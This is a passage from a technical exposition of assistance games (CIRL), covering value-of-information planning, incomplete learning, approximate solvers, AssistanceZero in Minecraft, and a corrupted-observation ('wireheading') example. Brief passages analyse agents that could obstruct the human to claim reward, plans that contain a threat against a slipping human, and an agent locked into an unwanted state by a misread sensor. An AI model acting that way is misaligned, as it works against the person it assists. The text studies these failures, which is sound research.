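An observation that doesn't itself reduce reward can't lower the expected return of an agent that plans this way. For a fixed plan, the expected return is an average over θ weighted by the agent's belief, so it is linear in that belief. V is the maximum of these linear functions at each belief, so it is convex. The expected belief after an observation equals the current belief, so by convexity the expected value after the observation is at least the current value. If making the observation reduces reward, the agent should make it only if the expected gain is larger than the reduction.

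The agent calculates rewards by averaging over its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a belief calculated from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so these averages are the true expected rewards. The agent therefore does not earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state, though it may seem to. In an assistance game, this requires a correct model of the human.

### Wait or commit

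Even with a correct human model, the optimal policy can leave the agent in the wrong state for ever. Suppose there are two states, and the human prefers one of them. Being in that state earns 1 per step and being in the other earns 0. The agent starts with even odds. At each step it can commit both players to one of the states for good, or it can wait. Waiting earns 0 for that step, but the agent sees the human point to a state, and she points to the one she prefers with probability 0.8. (A Boltzmann-rational human would do this if β times the difference in value were 1.39.)

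Each signal multiplies the odds of the state she pointed to by 4, so two opposite signals cancel out. The agent only needs to remember the *lead*, the number of signals for one state minus the number for the other. With a lead of n, the leading state has odds of 4ⁿ to 1.

Let γ = 0.9. Committing to the right state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Committing at once is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Waiting for one signal and then committing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, so the agent should wait.

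After the first signal, committing is worth 8. If the agent waits again, the second signal agrees with the first with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The belief then rises to 16/17 and a commitment is worth 9.41. Otherwise the agent is back at even odds, which are worth 7.2. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × (0.68 × 9.41 + 0.32 × 7.2) = 7.83

This is less than 8, so the agent commits after one signal. With probability 0.2 that signal is wrong, in which case both players spend the rest of the game in the state the human doesn't want.

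A more patient agent waits longer. With γ = 0.99, the right state is worth 100. At a lead of two, committing is worth 94.1 and waiting is worth 96.6. At a lead of three, committing is worth 98.5 and waiting is worth 98.0. The agent therefore commits at a lead of three, which takes 4.8 signals on average to reach. Its choice is permanently wrong with probability 1/65 (about 1.5 per cent). With γ = 0.999, it waits for a lead of five and is wrong with probability 1/1025.

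This probability stays above zero for every discount factor γ below 1. Even if the next signal were certain to reveal the human's preference, waiting for it would be worth γ/(1 − γ), while committing with a belief of p is worth p/(1 − γ), so the agent must commit once p exceeds γ. A finite number of signals never raises p to 1, so some chance of error always remains, and an agent that waited for certainty would wait forever and receive no reward.

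### Optimal policies that stop learning

In that example, the agent can't correct its mistake because the commitment is final. A mistake can also last when the agent can change its mind at every step, if its choices determine what evidence it gets.

Suppose the agent cooks for the human every day. Her usual dish is worth 0.6. A new dish is worth 1 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't, and the agent can tell whether she likes it by whether she eats it. The agent thinks she would like it with probability p. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooking the usual dish forever is worth 6. Trying the new dish once, and keeping it if she likes it, is worth 10p + 5.4(1 − p), which is more than 6 only if p is above about 0.13.

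If p is 0.1, the agent never cooks the new dish. One time in ten she would have liked it, but the agent never finds out because she has no chance to show it. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.015, but it stays above zero for every discount factor below 1.

Economists and statisticians call this *incomplete learning*, and they have studied it mostly in *bandit* problems, in which an actor repeatedly chooses among several options ("arms") and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. The best-known early result, by Michael Rothschild in 1974, concerns a seller who chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. Even under the optimal policy, there is a positive probability that the seller tries the better price, has an unlucky run of customers, and abandons that price for good. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown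 Parameters*, extended the analysis to a wider class of control problems, where the belief always converges but may not converge to the truth.

The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites later proofs for bandits with more arms and more general payoffs, and stresses that these results depend on discounting. Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule for an actor that doesn't discount leads to complete learning.

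An actor can stop exploring without ever ruling out the alternatives. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) gives an example with two arms, A and B. The actor is initially at least 90 per cent sure that A always pays 1/2, and it gives a good deal of weight to the possibility that trying B would earn nothing. If A does always pay 1/2, every optimal policy chooses A forever. The actor still gives some probability to many other possibilities about B, but none is ever likely enough to make trying B worthwhile.

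Unlike in the examples so far, lasting errors in some problems are not just bad luck and do not become rare as the actor becomes more patient. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) proved this in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*. They study an actor that chooses a number x at each step and sees the outcome y = α + βx plus random noise. (Here β is just the slope of a line.) The actor doesn't know α or β, updates its belief correctly, and takes the value of information fully into account.

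In one of their examples, a firm shifts its advertising by x, at a cost of x²/2, and observes sales y, which average α + βx. If the firm knew β, it would choose x = β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that α is 34 and β is 6. It chooses x = 6 and expects sales of 34 + 36 = 70. Its actual sales average 10 + 60 = 70, so it has no reason to revise its belief. It earns an average of 52 per step after costs, but would earn 60 with x = 10.

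To discover the mistake, the firm would have to vary x. If it always chooses the same x, it can't distinguish between lines that pass through the same point. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), shows that learning is complete only if the chosen actions vary enough. A firm that is already fairly sure of itself has little reason to vary them. A small deviation from the x that looks best costs little, but the information it brings is also worth little. With any fixed discount factor below 1, the incentive to experiment fades before the firm has learned the slope.

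Kaji and colleagues show that if the firm's belief is sufficiently concentrated near such a mistake, it stays nearby with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They also prove that if the prior puts all its weight on parameters that meet their regularity conditions, then with probability 1 every optimal policy fails to learn the true slope, for every discount factor below 1. Knowing this in advance does not give the firm a better policy.

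The theorem doesn't transfer directly to every assistance game, because it assumes that all the evidence comes from the outcomes of the actor's own choices. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data or naturally occurring variation could change the conclusion. The human is often an outside source of data, since she acts whether or not the agent experiments. The theorem is most relevant where the agent's choices limit what she can show it, as with the dish it never cooks.

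### Planning as if certainty were one step away

Solving the Bellman equation exactly is expensive, because the agent has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. A common shortcut is QMDP, which Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes as treating the problem as if it were fully observable. In an assistance game, the agent first calculates Q(s, a_R; θ), the expected return from doing a_R now and acting with full knowledge of θ from the next step on. It then chooses the action that maximises

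Σ_θ b(θ) Q(s, a_R; θ)

QMDP accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but assumes that all of it will vanish after one step, whatever the agent does. An agent using QMDP therefore has no reason to give up reward for information. Spaan concludes that it will not take informative actions and will fail where it needs to gather information repeatedly.

In the cooking example, the agent assumes that tomorrow it will know whether the human likes the new dish, even if it cooks the usual one today. Under this assumption, today's choice doesn't affect future rewards, so the agent compares only today's expected rewards, which are p for the new dish and 0.6 for the usual one. At p = 0.5, it cooks the usual dish forever and earns 6, although trying the new one would earn 7.7 on average.

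In the wait-or-commit example, QMDP makes the agent wait too long because it values waiting at γ/(1 − γ), as if the next signal were certain to reveal the human's preference. With γ = 0.9 this value is 9, so the agent commits only when its belief is above 0.9, which takes a lead of two instead of one. The longer wait slightly lowers the agent's expected return, but it also happens to make the agent less likely to end up in the wrong state forever.

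The same optimism does serious harm when gathering evidence reduces the agent's reward. In a modified version of the example, the human points to a state only when the agent asks her, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to ask once and then commit, which is worth 7.1. A QMDP agent assigns a value of 8.9 to asking, 5 to committing and 9 to doing nothing. It therefore does nothing, learns nothing and faces the same choice at the next step, so it never earns anything while it keeps expecting the answer to arrive by itself. QMDP gives no credit for the information that asking or waiting would provide, but it can greatly overvalue waiting as a way to put off a decision.

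Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend QMDP to assistance games with two decision-makers. They note that QMDP is optimistic in general but exact in their action-separable games, where a single human action reveals the goal without any loss of reward.

### Looking ahead to one answer

Another shortcut is to calculate the value of one more observation, assuming that the agent will act straight after it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use this rule for assistants built on language models, with a fixed model of the user. At each turn, the assistant lists some possible intentions behind the user's request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For a question it could ask, it simulates the user's answer under each intention and estimates how good its action would be after that answer. It asks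 the question if the expected result, minus the cost of asking and answering, is better than that of acting now.

An answer that tells the agent a lot about θ has no value here if it doesn't change what the agent should do, so the best question isn't necessarily the one that would reduce the agent's uncertainty most.

In a test on household tasks, an assistant using the rule satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of a simulated user's preferences, against 44 per cent for an assistant specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than always asking. In a question-answering task where the user could easily correct the assistant afterwards, the assistant often concluded that asking first had no benefit. When a mistake is easy to undo, the agent can act and learn from the correction. The users in these tests were also language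 models, though the assistant's internal model of the user differed from the simulator used to test it.

Looking only one answer ahead works poorly when single observations are weak. In the wait-or-commit example, an agent using this rule waits for the first signal, then considers whether to wait for a second. If the second signal agreed with the first, the agent would commit to the same state as before. If it disagreed, the odds would be even and the agent would have no reason to prefer the other state. The second signal alone can't improve the decision, so the agent commits at once, however patient it is. It would need at least two more signals to change its mind, but it looks only one ahead.

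| How the agent plans | Commits at a lead of | Wrong for ever | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.9, optimal | 1 | 1/5 | 7.2 |
| γ = 0.9, QMDP | 2 | 1/17 | 7.0 |
| γ = 0.9, one signal ahead | 1 | 1/5 | 7.2 |
| γ = 0.99, optimal | 3 | 1/65 | 93.8 |
| γ = 0.99, QMDP | 4 | 1/257 | 93.3 |
| γ = 0.99, one signal ahead | 1 | 1/5 | 79.2 |

The one-step rule happens to be optimal when γ = 0.9, but when γ = 0.99 it lowers the agent's expected return by about 15 per cent and makes a lasting mistake 13 times as likely. This weakness should matter less when the human answers in words, since one clear answer can resolve uncertainty that would remain after several noisy signals.

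## Computing the policy in larger problems

The Bellman equation in the last section takes the human's policy as given. To find an optimal policy pair, a planner has to choose both policies at once, because what the agent can infer from the human's action depends on her policy, and her best policy depends on how the agent will respond.

Decentralised POMDPs (Dec-POMDPs), which model team problems where the players see different things, are generally much harder to solve than POMDPs. General algorithms for them take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. A CIRL game is easier because only the human has private information, a single θ that never changes.

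### From two players to one planner

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to turn many team problems into problems with one decision-maker. In their smallest example, two controllers see a shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each picks one of two actions. A strategy gives an action for each of the four combinations of bits a controller can see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare.

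Suppose a coordinator sees only the shared bit and gives each controller a rule for turning its private bit into an action. Each controller has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared bit. The coordinator can find the best pair for each value separately, so it compares only 32 pairs. The controllers can do this calculation themselves in advance, so they don't need an actual coordinator.

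Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the idea to CIRL. Both players see the states and actions, so the coordinator can choose the agent's action directly. For the human, it chooses a rule δ that assigns an action to each θ, such as "bread for a sandwich, a tomato for soup". She knows θ, so she takes the action that δ assigns to it. The coordinator sees her action, updates its belief about θ and chooses again.

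The coordinator's problem is a POMDP because the coordinator is the only decision-maker and part of the state is hidden from it. The POMDP has |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair (s, θ). In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include everything each player has privately observed, which grows at every step. For every policy pair in the CIRL game, the coordinator has a policy with the same return, so solving the POMDP instead does not lower the best achievable return.

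The coordinator also uses the rule δ as its model of the human when it updates its belief by Bayes' rule. After action a_H, it keeps the values of θ for which δ(θ) = a_H, gives the others probability zero and rescales. If she chooses bread under the rule above, the coordinator learns that she wants a sandwich, but under the rule "bread for either meal" it learns nothing. The coordinator therefore decides how much her action will reveal when it chooses δ, and weighs that against the reward. In the kitchen with even odds and γ = 0.9, if the agent starts with meat, the first rule leads to a return of 0.9 and the second to at most 0.855.

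A POMDP planner needs to remember only its belief about the hidden state. Both players can see s, so the only hidden part here is θ. If two histories lead to the same s and the same belief about θ, the same plan is optimal after both.

The human has to keep track of the agent's belief too. Suppose there are four possible goals, the state doesn't change, and she can send signal A or B in each of two steps. She can tell the agent which goal she has by using a different sequence for each one: AA, AB, BA or BB. If her goal corresponds to AB, she has to send A first and then B, because the agent's belief has changed after the first signal, even though the state and her goal θ have not.

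The difficulty is the number of rules. Each coordinator action combines one of the agent's actions with a rule for the human, so there are

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|

possible actions. The kitchen has four actions for each player (three ingredients or nothing) and two meals, which makes 4² · 4 = 64. With ten meals there would be 4¹⁰ · 4, or about 4.2 million. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the number itself would have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ digits.

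The reduction is exact, but it assumes the human follows the coordinator's rules perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in reality, since nobody can program the human. They suggest, though, that the computed rules might help train people to be better teachers.

### Computing the human's reply inside the update

Malik and colleagues' algorithm avoids listing the rules. It is a version of value iteration, which builds plans backwards from the last step. A plan σ consists of the agent's next action a_R and a further plan v(a_H) for each action a_H the human might take. For every plan, the algorithm stores a list of values α_σ(s, θ), each of which is the expected return if the agent follows the plan from state s and the human's reward parameter is θ.

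Ordinary value iteration on the coordinator's POMDP has to evaluate each plan together with every possible rule for the human. But the plan already specifies how the agent will respond to each of her actions, and she knows θ, so her best action can be calculated directly. With rewards that depend on the joint action, the value of each of her actions is

Q_H(s, a_H; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α_v(a_H)(s′, θ)

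and the value of the plan is

α_σ(s, θ) = max over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H; θ)

In the kitchen example with two steps left and an empty counter, one plan is for the agent to add meat first, then add nothing if the human also added meat, and add bread otherwise. The table gives Q_H for each of the human's first actions, assuming she makes the best move in the last step.

| Human's first action | Counter after one step | Agent's next action | Q_H for a sandwich | Q_H for soup |
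| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread | (1, 1, 0) | bread | 0.9 | 0 |
| Meat | (0, 2, 0) | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tomato | (0, 1, 1) | bread | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | (0, 1, 0) | bread | 0.9 | 0 |

The update takes the highest number in each of the last two columns, so this plan is worth 0.9 for either meal. After doing this for every plan, the algorithm picks the one with the highest average value under the agent's initial belief.

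Malik and colleagues proved that the policy found this way is optimal. Once the agent's responses are fixed, the human's best action when she wants soup doesn't depend on what she would do if she wanted a sandwich, so the algorithm can find her action for each θ separately. This takes |A_H| · |Θ| comparisons rather than |A_H|^|Θ|. For ten meals and four actions, that is 40 rather than 1,048,576. Fixing the responses first also removes the circularity between her policy and the agent's belief, because the plan lists responses to her actions and the belief is needed only to choose between finished plans.

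This helped in their 2018 timing tests, where the ordinary method used up all 16 gigabytes of memory on problems with two ingredients and four or more recipes.

| Recipes | Ordinary value iteration (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | failed | 0.16 |
| 5 | failed | 0.22 |
| 6 | failed | 0.31 |

Adding ingredients was harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the ordinary method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Each extra ingredient adds an action for the agent and another human action that every plan must cover. If the agent and the human have four actions each, there are 4 plans for the last step, 4 · 4⁴ = 1,024 for the last two and about 4.4 trillion for the last three, unless the algorithm discards plans that are never best.

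### Giving up exactness, then the optimal human

For larger games, Malik and colleagues put the same update into two approximate algorithms. The first, point-based value iteration, computes plans only for a sample of beliefs. They proved that its error is at most

(R_max − R_min) ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest distance from any belief the agent could reach to the nearest belief in the sample. This is a weak guarantee when the agent is patient. If rewards range from 0 to 1, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the error bound is 4, although no policy in the cooking game can earn more than 1. In practice the algorithm did much better than the bound. In an hour it reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with up to seven ingredients, while the standard version earned nothing with five.

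The second algorithm, POMCP, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game and devotes more simulations to actions that have gone well so far. The adapted version also keeps a running estimate of how good each human action is for each θ, and uses it to simulate the human's choices. With four ingredients and four recipes, this version reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.51 for a method designed for teams. Its estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, but they are not guaranteed to be optimal after any fixed number. The largest cooking game solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

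The update can also allow for human mistakes. Instead of taking the maximum over her actions, the algorithm averages their values, weighted by the probability that she chooses each one:

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H; θ)

Here π_H can be the Boltzmann formula or any other model in which her choice depends on the Q-values. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5 in the first step and makes no mistakes in the second, the plan in the table above is worth 0.890 for a sandwich and 0.871 for soup. The value for soup is lower because only one of her four actions leads to it.

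The proof of optimality relies on the maximum, so it doesn't cover this version, and value iteration can miss the best plan. Suppose the right action is worth 1 to the human, and a slip is worth 0.6 because the agent repairs most of the damage. With β = 5, she slips 12 per cent of the time and the expected return is 0.95. If the agent planned to leave the damage unrepaired, a slip would be worth 0, so she would slip only 0.7 per cent of the time and the expected return would be 0.99. The plan with the highest expected return can therefore include a threat that the agent would have no reason to carry out after she had slipped. Value iteration doesn't find this plan because it discards the worse response before it computes her choice. An agent that repairs the damage isn't optimal for the problem as stated, though most people would probably prefer it.

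In simulated cooking with three ingredients, a human and agent following optimal policies always made the right meal. When the human instead acted as an expert would alone, and the agent expected this, the pair failed up to half the time. In one optimal solution, the human adds a tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a step if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the agent infer which meal she wants. As the table shows, adding bread would signal a sandwich just as well in a two-meal game if the agent expected it. Malik and colleagues also found that success fell sharply in simulations where the human did not teach.

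They also ran a small pilot study with 12 people, who cooked with a virtual agent that expected teaching and with one that expected ordinary expert behaviour. Each task lasted two steps, so nobody could finish the recipe alone. The difference in success over all the tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The agent that expected teaching did clearly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with two to four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the agent that expected teaching. The experimenters had told them which agent was the "student" and which was the "observer", although many said they had behaved the same way with both. The study is too small and its tasks too short to establish whether people teach in long collaborations.

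According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, planning over beliefs is still too slow to use while the agent is acting, even with the modified update. Their one-round procedure avoids such planning, but only in action-separable games.

### Learning a policy for a fixed human model

Laidlaw and colleagues use a different approach for much larger games. They first fix a human model, which leaves the agent with an ordinary POMDP, and then look for the agent's best response to that model. This does not produce an optimal policy pair, and the agent's policy is only as good as the human model.

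One test uses a game based on Minecraft, in which the human and the agent build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions and only the human can see the plan. Each position can hold one of ten block types, including air, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the shared reward, and doing either incorrectly subtracts 1. The researchers drew the houses from a collection people built in Minecraft and kept some aside for testing.

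A table of probabilities for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses would be too large to store, so the AssistanceZero algorithm replaces the exact belief with a neural network. The network receives the history of the game and produces four outputs: a suggested distribution over the agent's actions, an estimate of the future return, a prediction of the human's next action and a prediction of the house. The house prediction gives a probability for each of the ten block types at each position, so it needs only 11,000 numbers.

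AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can compute the result of each move from the rules of the game. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict the human's actions and the reward.

Each simulation in the search starts from the current history h. The algorithm picks the agent's action a that maximises

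Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

where Q is the average return from a in earlier simulations, π is the network's suggestion, N(h) is the number of actions tried from h so far, N(h, a) is how many of those were a, and c controls how much the search explores. It then draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the next state. To estimate the reward, it averages over the predicted block types. It repeats this until it reaches a history it has not searched before, where the network estimates the remaining return, and then uses the result to update the averages along the path. After many simulations, the agent favours the actions that the search tried most often.

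During training, the agent plays many games with the human model. The simulator stores the true plan of the house, so after each game the researchers can train the network on that plan, the human model's actions, the actual return and the choices made by the search. They then repeat the cycle of playing and training.

### Why the standard method learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. They tested both methods on 1,000 games with unseen houses, using a human model trained to imitate recordings of people.

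| Agent | House completed (%) | Human's building actions | Built by the agent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

The agent trained with PPO gave no help. A block that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, and doing nothing has a reward of zero, so placing the block is worthwhile only if p is above one half. If the agent picks at random among the nine solid block types, p is at most 1/9 and the expected reward is at most about −0.78. The agent would have to learn to predict the house before building became worthwhile, and PPO has to learn this from the same reward signal that it uses to choose actions.

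That signal is very noisy because the reward also includes the results of the human's actions, which the agent controls only indirectly, and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the data is that placing and breaking blocks leads to penalties, so the policy settles on building almost nothing. Much better policies exist, but the training method fails to find them. In the last section, by contrast, never cooking the new dish was optimal given the agent's evidence.

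The best PPO variant rewarded the agent only for blocks it placed itself and had an extra training term that encouraged correct placements. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the agent only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The two players also no longer share a reward, so the game is no longer an assistance game.

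AssistanceZero avoids the problem by learning from the true plans to predict the house. Its predictions can improve even when the agent isn't building, because it still sees the human build. Prediction alone doesn't seem to be enough, and the agent also has to use its predictions in planning. When the researchers added a house-prediction term to the best PPO variant, the agent's share of the building fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent.

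Memory also mattered. In a separate test, the full AssistanceZero network built 25 per cent of the house, while a version without recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, built none of it. This fits the theory, since the agent needs to carry a belief forward. The search mattered mainly during training, as the trained network did equally well without it at test time.

### The study with people

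For the study with human participants, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the agent with the hybrid human model that plans ahead but starts from imitated behaviour. In simulation, the agent reduced this model's building actions from 245 to 179. For comparison, they trained another agent roughly the way companies begin training chatbots, first to predict what the human would do and then to imitate an expert helper. This second agent reduced the human model's building actions only to 241.

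Sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. Then they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained agent, once with the AssistanceZero agent and once with an expert human helper. The researchers varied the order of these four builds to balance out the effect of practice. Participants didn't know which helper they had.

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero agent than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained agent and 4.0 for the human expert. The way it responded to corrections impressed them. If it built the walls too high and a participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, the agent broke the rest.

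These results are evidence that a good human model can produce a useful agent for real people, at least in a task where mistakes are easy to see and undo. They come without a mathematical guarantee. The network's belief is approximate, nobody knows how far the policy is from the best response, and the human model is based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. The formal model also assumes that the human's action depends only on the state and θ. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but in the 2016 result the human's policy can also depend on the agent's belief, as it must in the example with four goals and two signals. The imitation models that Laidlaw and colleagues trained predicted people better when they were given the history.

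### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how much an algorithm can guarantee if it must also run quickly. They study a game repeated for T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and acts, the agent responds to her action, and both see a reward between 0 and 1. Preferences can change between rounds in any way, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on what the players do.

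They measure performance by *assistance regret*. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, this is

α · (total reward of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

If the regret grows more slowly than T, the players' average reward eventually reaches at least α times that of the best pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that achieve this with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) and run in time polynomial in the numbers of preferences, actions and rounds.

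To see where this fraction comes from, suppose the agent can serve one of several platters. The reward is 1 if the platter contains the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise. The human has k signals that only inform the agent, and the agent assigns a platter to each. She then sends a signal that gets her the dish she wants, if there is one. The players succeed whenever at least one of the k platters includes her dish, so the problem is to choose k platters that together cover as many dishes as possible.

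An obvious method, repeatedly adding the platter that covers the most new dishes, can miss the best choice. Suppose there are six dishes, two signals and three platters, containing dishes 1–3, 4–6 and 2–5. The method picks 2–5 first, and its second platter can add only one more dish, for a total of five. The other two platters together cover all six.

Its loss is limited, however, because a platter never adds more to a large selection than to a small one, a property known as *submodularity*. At every stage, adding all k platters from the best selection would make up the whole shortfall, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/k of it. After k choices, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, a fraction that approaches 1/e as k grows.

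Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that assistance games have the same structure even when the human's action affects the reward. As in the modified Bellman update, the human's best action for each θ is easy to find once the agent's response to each human action is fixed. Choosing an agent policy therefore means choosing one response to each human action, and each added response is worth less when the policy already includes other good ones. Their algorithm searches over fractional versions of these policies and then rounds the result to an actual one.

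They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes. Most computer scientists believe that RP and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. The proof uses Uriel Feige's 1998 result that, given a collection of sets, it is NP-hard to tell whether some k of them cover everything or no k of them cover noticeably more than 1 − 1/e of it. If a fast learning algorithm could guarantee more than that fraction, one could turn the collection into a platter game, run the algorithm and see from its score which case it was.

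The exact algorithm of Malik and colleagues is consistent with this hardness result because it isn't efficient in the worst case. Their update avoids listing the human's rules, but the number of agent plans still grows exponentially with the number of human actions. Even in a single round with 20 actions for each player, the agent has 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, plans. The hardness result holds even if one planner controls both players, so better communication between them would not remove it.

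Coordination adds a further difficulty. In the algorithms for separate players, the human uses past preferences to compute a good policy pair and follows her half of it. The agent doesn't know its own half, but it learns from the rewards which response to each of her actions works best. This succeeds only if she rarely changes policy and the agent adapts quickly when she does. The regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, the regret grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

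These results concern the long run. If each player has four actions and the unstated constants are taken as 1, the bound for players without a code is informative only after more than 200 billion rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be loose. The guarantee also holds only if the human carries out her side of the algorithm, although the agent doesn't need a model of how she chooses.

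The guarantee requires that preferences don't react to the players. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the players' earlier moves, there are games with three preferences and two human actions in which any pair of learning algorithms has a regret of at least T/6 against the full reward of the best pair. The guarantee therefore might not cover a human whose wants change in response to the agent's behaviour.

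Each round also starts afresh, so a wrong response lowers only that round's reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, where an early mistake can determine which states are reachable later.

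## Why the optimal policy can be to stay in the wrong state

An agent can update its belief correctly, plan exactly and still keep both players forever in a state the human wants to leave. Everitt and colleagues showed this with a two-state example in which the agent misreads one of the human's actions. Everitt first sketched the example in *CIRL Wireheading*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (tom4everitt, 2017). Under Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition of a CIRL game, both players observe each other's actions, so the example is strictly a CIRL game with a faulty sensor added.

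### Two states and a misread action

The states s₁ and s₂ are like two rooms, with glare in the second that makes the human's gestures hard to tell apart on the agent's camera. At each step the agent chooses a₁, a₂ or w. Action a₁ takes both players to s₁ and a₂ takes them to s₂, whatever the human does. Her action affects the next state only if the agent chooses w.

The human's two actions are h₁ and h₂ (the paper's a₁ᴴ and a₂ᴴ). If the agent chooses w in s₁, both players stay in s₁ whichever action she picks. If it chooses w in s₂, her action affects their chance of leaving, which also depends on a number p that the agent doesn't know.

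The agent considers two hypotheses. Under H1, the human prefers s₁, p is 0.5, and s₂ is corrupt, so the agent misreads her there. Under H2, she prefers s₂, p is 0, and the agent sees everything correctly. (The labels have nothing to do with the imagined players in the block-building game.)

| Human's action in s₂ when the agent chooses w | Chance of moving to s₁ | Under H1 (p = 0.5) | Under H2 (p = 0) |
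| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | 1 − p | 0.5 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0.5 − p | 0 | 0.5 |

If H1 is true, she does h₁, because h₁ gets them out half of the time and h₂ never does. If H2 is true, she does h₂, because h₂ keeps them in s₂ half of the time and h₁ never does. The agent sees h₂ in both cases.

| When the agent chooses w in s₂ | H1 | H2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human's true action | h₁ | h₂ |
| Action the agent sees | h₂ | h₂ |
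| Chance of moving to s₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent observes only the last two rows, and they are the same under both hypotheses.

The text of both the long and conference versions of the paper gives the 50 per cent transition as s₁ → s₂. This must be a misprint for s₂ → s₁, since the human is acting in s₂ and the figure shows that her action has no effect in s₁. Everitt's forum post swaps the labels of her actions, so there she does h₂ to reach s₁ and the agent sees h₁.

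Another difference is that the post's agent knows the transition probabilities. With the paper's numbers, an agent that knew p was 0.5 would expect h₂ never to get them out of s₂, so the first time they moved to s₁ after an apparent h₂, it would know that it had misread her. An agent that doesn't know p can explain the same move by supposing that p is 0.

### Why the belief stops moving

Everitt and colleagues assume only that the agent thinks corruption is less likely than no corruption. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 0.1 to s₂ being corrupt, 0.5 to the human preferring each state, and 0.5 to each of p = 0 and p = 0.5. These three unknowns are independent and have eight possible combinations. The agent then chooses w in s₂ a few times and sees h₂ every time. The players sometimes move and sometimes stay.

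These observations rule out six of the eight combinations. For example, if the human preferred s₁ and the agent saw her correctly, it would see h₁. If she preferred s₂ and p were 0.5, her h₂ would keep them there every time. The two combinations left are H1, which began with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, and H2, which began with 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the agent gives H2 a probability of 0.9.

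Further observations leave the belief there. Whether the players move or stay, the probability of what the agent sees is 0.5 under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule gives

b′(H2) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A thousand more observations would multiply the odds by 1 a thousand times.

### What staying and waiting are worth

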